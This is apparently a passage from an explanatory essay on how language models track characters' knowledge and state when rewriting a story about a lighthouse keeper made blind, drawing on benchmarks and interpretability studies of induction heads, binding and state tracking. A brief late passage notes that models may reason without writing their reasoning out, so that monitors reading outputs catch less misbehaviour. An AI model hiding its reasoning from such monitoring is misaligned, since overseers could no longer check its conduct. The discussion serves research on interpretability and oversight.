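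Yang and colleagues then told the models to pay attention to what each character knows. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points in the first test and 12.6 in the second, and the best model reached 85 per cent at choosing the next action. The models could evidently track characters' knowledge better than they did by default. They may also have treated the question as asking for the next event in the plot instead of Mark's next move. If a story mentions a bleeding man in the bushes, someone will probably find him, so a model predicting the plot might choose the ambulance.

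The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the sentences a model identified as wrong matched the altered ones. For the flawed stories, GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 without help. Highlighting the error and the event behind it raised the score to 0.30, and telling the model to consider what the character knew raised it to 0.61. Finding the right sentences was only part of the difficulty, so an experimenter who uses a model to check rewrites about a blind keeper should ask it whether Marta could know each thing she acts on, as well as whether the story is consistent.

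### Writing consistently and detecting inconsistency

FlawedFictions offers some evidence that a model that can write a consistent story cannot always spot an inconsistent one. Ahuja and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to rewrite stories because they judged it much better at this than GPT-4o. Yet when both models reasoned step by step about whether a story had a contradiction, GPT-4-turbo was right 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 64 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, also at 57 per cent, wrote the modern retellings with the fewest reported contradictions. But the detector came from the same model family and may have been lenient towards Haiku's stories, as Pombal and colleagues' work on self-preference suggests.

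Writing a story without contradictions is a different task from finding them in a finished one. A checker has to work out which statements might conflict, and a story of eight sentences has 28 pairs of sentences to compare, while one of 40 has 780. A writer only has to make the next sentence fit what came before, and can leave out difficult facts. The rewrite that gave Marta a dog and a white cane contained no contradiction because the model had removed the trawler. The same model might still fail to detect the contradiction about the green hull in a story written by someone else.

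Conversely, a model might make a mistake while writing a story that it would easily recognise if asked about it later. To write a consistent story, it has to get every sentence right, and one unlucky word early on can commit it to a mistake. Unlike writing, checking also requires a standard for what counts as a contradiction, and Gemini's many false alarms show that a bad standard can spoil a checker's results.

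A model may have particular trouble noticing its own mistakes. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that QwQ 32B recognised flaws in its own reasoning about riddles in 17.3 per cent of cases, compared with 44.1 per cent for another model's reasoning. This gap may arise without any bias towards its own work, because a model's finished answer contains the errors it failed to catch while writing, and those are probably the hardest for it to detect.

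The strongest recent models may have closed the gap in some fields. In two families of mechanics problems from *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved valid problems in 164 of 166 trials and rejected flawed ones in 164 of 166. GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes in 70 trials of each kind. But mechanics problems can be checked against settled laws, whereas a story can have its own rules. None of the story tests described here included these two models, and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 can't show how well the newer models would detect a plot hole.

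An experimenter could test both abilities on the same stories. She would have two models rewrite the lighthouse story many times with a blind keeper, and ask people to mark the leftovers. Then, in new conversations, each model would check all the rewrites without being told which model wrote them. If a model often leaves the green hull in but catches it when checking, a second pass could repair its rewrites. If it misses the hull in its own rewrites but catches it in the other model's, the experimenter should have the models check each other's work.

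## What the comparison can and cannot show about mechanism

With enough runs and controls, an experimenter can show that Marta's blindness makes a model replace the green hull with the knock of an engine. The experiment still won't show how the model does it, because more than one internal procedure could produce the same rewrites. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about research into how neural networks work internally, describes it as a fundamental limit on methods that study only inputs and outputs.

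### Two procedures that give the same rewrite

Imagine two computer programs, a copier and a record-keeper. Each receives the lighthouse story and the request to replace Marta with blind Tomas.

The copier goes through the source text in order. It changes "Marta" to "Tomas" and "she" to "he". When a phrase is rare in texts about blind people, it substitutes a common phrase from such texts that fits the same place, so "saw" becomes "heard" and "its green hull" becomes "the knock of its engine". It copies everything else.

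The record-keeping program first lists facts about each character, such as what he can see, is carrying and knows. It checks each sentence against the list before writing it. Because Tomas can't see, he can't recognise the trawler by its colour, so the program substitutes something he could have heard.

The two programs produce identical rewrites, and running the same edit a thousand more times would not distinguish them. If a copier missed the green hull, someone could add the missing phrase to its tables, and do the same after every other failure, until it fit all the results so far. The edit can therefore rule out a copier with particular tables, but not copying by association in general.

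### Edits that separate the two procedures

To tell the programs apart, the experimenter needs edits for which they would write different texts.

| Edit | Source text | Target edit | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters exchange traits | Marta is sharp-eyed and her nephew Piet is blind. She spots a trawler, and he hears its engine. | Marta is blind and Piet is sharp-eyed. | Piet has to spot the trawler, and Marta has to hear it. |
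| A state changes midway | Marta reads the barometer at noon and a ship's name at dusk. | An exploding lamp blinds her in the afternoon. | She can still read the barometer, but not the ship's name. |
| Cause and consequence share no words | Marta's only boathouse key is in her coat. She hangs the coat by the stove and later unlocks the boathouse. | She lends the coat, key and all, to a postman, who leaves on the supply boat. | She can't unlock the boathouse. |

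The copier fails all three. When the characters exchange traits, both versions contain a blind person and a sharp-eyed one, so its tables do not lead it to move either verb. It treats "reads" the same at noon and at dusk, so it changes both or neither. Lending a coat does not make "unlocks" an unusual word, so the copier has no basis for changing that verb.

A model could still pass all three tests without keeping a list. A more elaborate copier could store separate associations for each name and give priority to the latest statement. But it would then be linking traits to characters and updating those links, which is much of what keeping a record means. Rewrites alone can't show where and when the network does this.

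Schuster and Linzen (2022) faced a similar problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*. They tested whether the models gave "it was the best thing at the picnic" a higher probability, relative to the neutral "it's not a big deal", after "Michael baked a cake" than after "Michael didn't bake a cake". For three of the four kinds of contrast they tried, the models did so on almost every item. The models may have registered that there was no cake in the second case, or they may have learned that a negative clause is often followed by an "it" that refers to nothing in particular.

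Schuster and Linzen therefore put both cases into one sentence, in which Mary finds a shirt in a shop but fails to find a hat. "The shirt is blue" can come next, but "The hat is blue" cannot. Both continuations follow the same negation, so a model has to connect the negation with the right noun. All the models had trouble with these sentences, and their answers were not systematic. Those models are long out of date, but the exchange of traits between Marta and Piet uses the same principle.

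### Are induction heads enough?

Benzon's suggestion that induction heads could do the rewriting offers a specific mechanism to test. A language model processes each token in a series of stages called layers. Many layers contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head works together with an attention head in an earlier layer. In the lighthouse story, they could copy the name "Gull Rock" like this:

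1. As the network processes the source text, the earlier head adds information about each token to the token after it. The activations at "Rock" now contain the information that "Gull" came before.
2. Later, the model has just written "Gull" in the rewrite. The induction head compares "Gull" with the stored information and finds a match at "Rock".
3. The induction head copies "Rock" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

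The same steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that this mechanism might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 models and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they removed an attention head. The table gives their assessment of the evidence.

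| Claim | Small models with only attention heads | Small standard models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the work | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of the work | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the small models with only attention heads, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run removal tests on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Their main evidence there was that induction heads appeared at the same point in training when in-context learning improved sharply.

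They also suggested that induction heads in large models can match tokens that are merely similar. In the largest model, one such head helped translate between English, French and German. Another was tested on lines that each paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, and it placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The researchers could not yet explain in detail how these heads worked.

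*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests that removed attention heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using artificial sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could do some of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

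None of these experiments involved revising a story. The mechanism fits protected text well, since "The tide was still rising" only has to be copied. A change of name is harder to explain because the source text has no continuation of "Tomas" to copy, but an approximate match with "Marta" could still lead to "had kept the lighthouse".

Sentence 6 is harder to explain. Once the model has written "He knew the boat by its", the closest match in the source text continues with "green hull", so an induction head would promote those words even when the keeper is blind. Some other mechanism has to outweigh it. A copying head also couldn't supply the engine's knock, which appears in neither the source text nor the instruction. Induction heads could therefore explain how a model preserves a story, and perhaps why it leaves details in by mistake, but they can't be enough to rewrite one.

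An experimenter with an open model could check this by removing its induction heads while it edits the text to make Marta blind, then repeating the edit with the same number of other heads removed instead. If induction heads mainly copy, removing them should damage the protected text and make leftovers rarer.

### How models link details to characters

To give each character the right trait, a network has to connect the two, which researchers call binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found three ways language models retrieve such connections. Suppose a text says "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then asks what Tim loves. A model could answer "tea" by going to the fourth clause (the positional mechanism), by finding what goes with Tim (lexical), or by following a pointer to the word "tea" itself (reflexive).

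The correct answer is the same each way, so the researchers had to intervene in the network. They ran the model on a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", which asks what Ann loves. They then copied the activations at the last token into the run on the first text. The new answer depends on what those activations carry:

| Information in the copied activations | Answer to the first text |
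|---|---|
| Go to the second clause | Jam |
| Find what goes with Ann | Ale |
| Go to the word "pie" | Pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers in the middle. For Gemma 2 2B, one of the smaller models, they built a formula that combined all three mechanisms to predict the answer probabilities after such swaps. It scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely.

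A story with two characters may therefore be too easy, because a model could tell Marta and Piet apart by their order. A larger cast with the blind character in the middle would be harder. When none of the three mechanisms predicted the model's answer, the answer usually came from a group close to the one that position indicated. The equivalent mistake in a story would be giving a character the trait of someone introduced just before or after them.

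In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how language models track what characters know, using short stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. In one pair of stories, the first mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer to its question is coffee. The second story mentions tea first, and the right answer to its question is tea. The researchers copied activations from the last token of the second story's question into the same position in the first.

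When Prakash and colleagues did this in Llama 3 70B beyond layer 56, the answer changed to tea in all 80 cases of this kind. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to beer, which was wrong for both questions. Those layers evidently carried something like "the first drink" instead of the name of a drink, and the network looked up the name later. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback and say it differs fundamentally from an induction head. The network places one copy of a reference at the drink and another at the question, then matches the two. They tested only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account explains the model's successes better than its failures.

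### What happens when a fact changes

In both studies, most facts stayed fixed once the text had stated them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used short texts in which objects move in and out of seven numbered boxes. A typical text lists the boxes' contents, gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the".

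The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the contents of the boxes from the activations of CodeLlama 13B at the final token. For objects mentioned in the text, classifiers predicting which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Classifiers predicting only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The model apparently gathered the relevant information when it reached the question, rather than keeping a running list of all the boxes.

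It also used a shortcut for removed objects. In the original test, each object appeared in only one box. A model could therefore answer correctly by marking a removed object as gone from every box, and Tang and colleagues found signs that CodeLlama did so. They wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which this shortcut would give the wrong answer:

- The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3.
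- There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes only the one in Box 0.
- The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object and how many of these failures the researchers could fix by erasing the mark from the activations.

| Situation | CodeLlama 13B: failed | Fixed | Llama 3.1 70B: failed | Fixed |
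|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat not in the named box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two pills | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Peach put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

An experimenter can use the same idea in a story. Suppose Marta and Piet each carry a lantern, and the target edit makes Piet drop his into the sea. If Marta's lantern disappears too, the model may be using a similar shortcut. The experimenter could not detect this if the story had only one lantern.

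Two models can also solve the same problem in different ways. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to work out the order of three or five objects after a series of rearrangements. Some models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Others first worked out whether the rearrangements amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the right order among the rest by combining rearrangements in a similar way. Sometimes two models that learned different methods differed only in the order of their training data.

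Both kinds of model did well on sequences about as long as those in their training data. On longer ones, the models that used the odd-or-even step began to get the full order wrong while still getting that step right. In the other models, both parts failed at the same length. Errors on longer sequences therefore helped to distinguish algorithms that gave the same answers on shorter ones. Li and colleagues left open whether models use either algorithm for situations described in ordinary language.

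### Finding a fact in the network is not enough

If a classifier can tell from a network's activations that Marta is blind, the network must contain some trace of her blindness. But the word "blind" is in the context, so the trace could be there even if the network doesn't use it to choose "heard". The classifier in the study about a vegetarian eating a cheeseburger has the same limitation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The position paper includes a similar demonstration with a copy of BERT, a language model, whose weights had been set at random, so it had learned nothing about films or language. A simple classifier using the network's activations could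 still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. An experimenter who trains a classifier to detect Marta's blindness should therefore also try it on a randomised copy of the network.

Altering the activations is a stronger test because it shows whether the output depends on them. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a classifier could detect that an object had been removed, using the activations at either the object's name or the box number. Erasing this information at the object's name often made the model answer as if the object were still in the box. Erasing it at the box number didn't, even though the classifier was more accurate there.

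For the lighthouse story, an experimenter could copy activations from a run with a blind keeper into a run with a sharp-eyed one, just before the model describes how she recognises the trawler. If the model then has her recognise it by its engine, and its description of the tide doesn't change, those activations affect the detail that should depend on her sight. Copying activations from a run in which Marta has red hair would be a useful control.

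Interventions can also mislead. A network may have several routes to the same output, each sufficient by itself, so disabling one may change nothing. Tang and colleagues' failure to restore objects at the box number is therefore not complete proof that the information there is unused, although strengthening the opposite signal didn't work either. Overwriting activations can also open a route that the network doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which intervention methods produced several incompatible explanations of one network, and even explanations of random networks.

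### What a failed edit leaves open

A green hull also doesn't show that the model had no representation of Marta's blindness. The model may have taken the instruction "change only Marta's eyesight" literally. It may tend to leave sentences unchanged, or a tendency to copy may have outweighed its representation of her blindness.

Tang and colleagues' repairs show that a model can give a wrong answer even when it holds the right information. When CodeLlama left the second pill out of Box 3, erasing one mark restored the pill to the answer in 73 per cent of cases. The network had evidently kept enough information to connect the pill with the box, but the mark suppressed it.

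People also give answers that are scored as wrong for reasons other than missing knowledge. Schuster and Linzen asked people which sentence made more sense after "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat." Many chose "It is very noisy at night", which seems to refer to a rat that may not exist. The researchers concluded that these people had probably taken the noise as a reason to doubt that Carla would get one. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that people can't keep track of whether something mentioned in a sentence exists.

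An experimenter could ask the model afterwards whether Marta could have seen the hull. A correct answer would show that the model can work this out, but not that it represented the problem when it wrote the sentence. Tang and colleagues found that models gather information when they reach a question, so the question itself may prompt the computation.

If the model fails across several wordings and even with a hint, it becomes more plausible that it has no representation of the fact, because these tests can rule out some of the other explanations. Even a classifier that finds no trace of the fact can't prove that it is absent, because the network may store it in a form too complicated for that classifier to detect.

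### Thinking text and editing tools

The discussion so far has been about a single pass, which is one run of the network that produces one token. A model that writes thinking text can also keep a record outside the network. It might write "Tomas is blind, so he can't see the green hull", and later passes can use that sentence. In this case the record-keeper is no longer purely hypothetical, but its list is in the context instead of the activations.

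Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps partly because it divides the task into shorter stretches, so the network doesn't have to maintain the removal signal for as long. Their classifiers read this signal at the box number less accurately when the instruction came later in the text.

But the thinking text may leave out much of the work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the model replaces the hull without ever mentioning it in the thinking text, the network may have found the problem without describing it.

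A model with editing tools can issue a command that replaces sentence 6 and leaves the rest of the file alone. The mention of the tide then stays the same because the software didn't touch it, so the result doesn't show how well the network copies text. Before comparing two models, an experimenter should check that they match in whether they have such tools and whether they write thinking text.

### Why behavioural evidence is still useful

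Usually only the developer of a commercial model can inspect its activations, but anyone with access to the model can ask it to rewrite a story. Olsson and colleagues could inspect Anthropic's models because they worked at the company. The other studies of model internals described here used open models, most of them much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Outsiders can get only behavioural evidence about many current systems.

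Even a team with full access may decide not to pursue a full explanation. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, and now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety within 18 months. Among other reasons, Lindsey says that misbehaviour by AI systems needs to be investigated, and is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

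In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that networks are much easier to read than most of the field had thought. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. But someone who understands each neuron still has to work out how the neurons combine when the model revises a story.

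Researchers studying mechanism can use behavioural results to identify what they need to explain. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 updated the repeated numbers in Kruthof's papers far more reliably than the free paraphrases. A proposed mechanism for revision that predicts equal success on both must be wrong or incomplete, even if its diagram of the network is convincing.

Behaviour can also rule out a mechanism without looking inside the network. A copier that doesn't connect traits with characters can't reliably handle the exchange between Marta and Piet. If a model handles such exchanges correctly in story after story, with unfamiliar names and the characters in either order, it isn't using that kind of copier.
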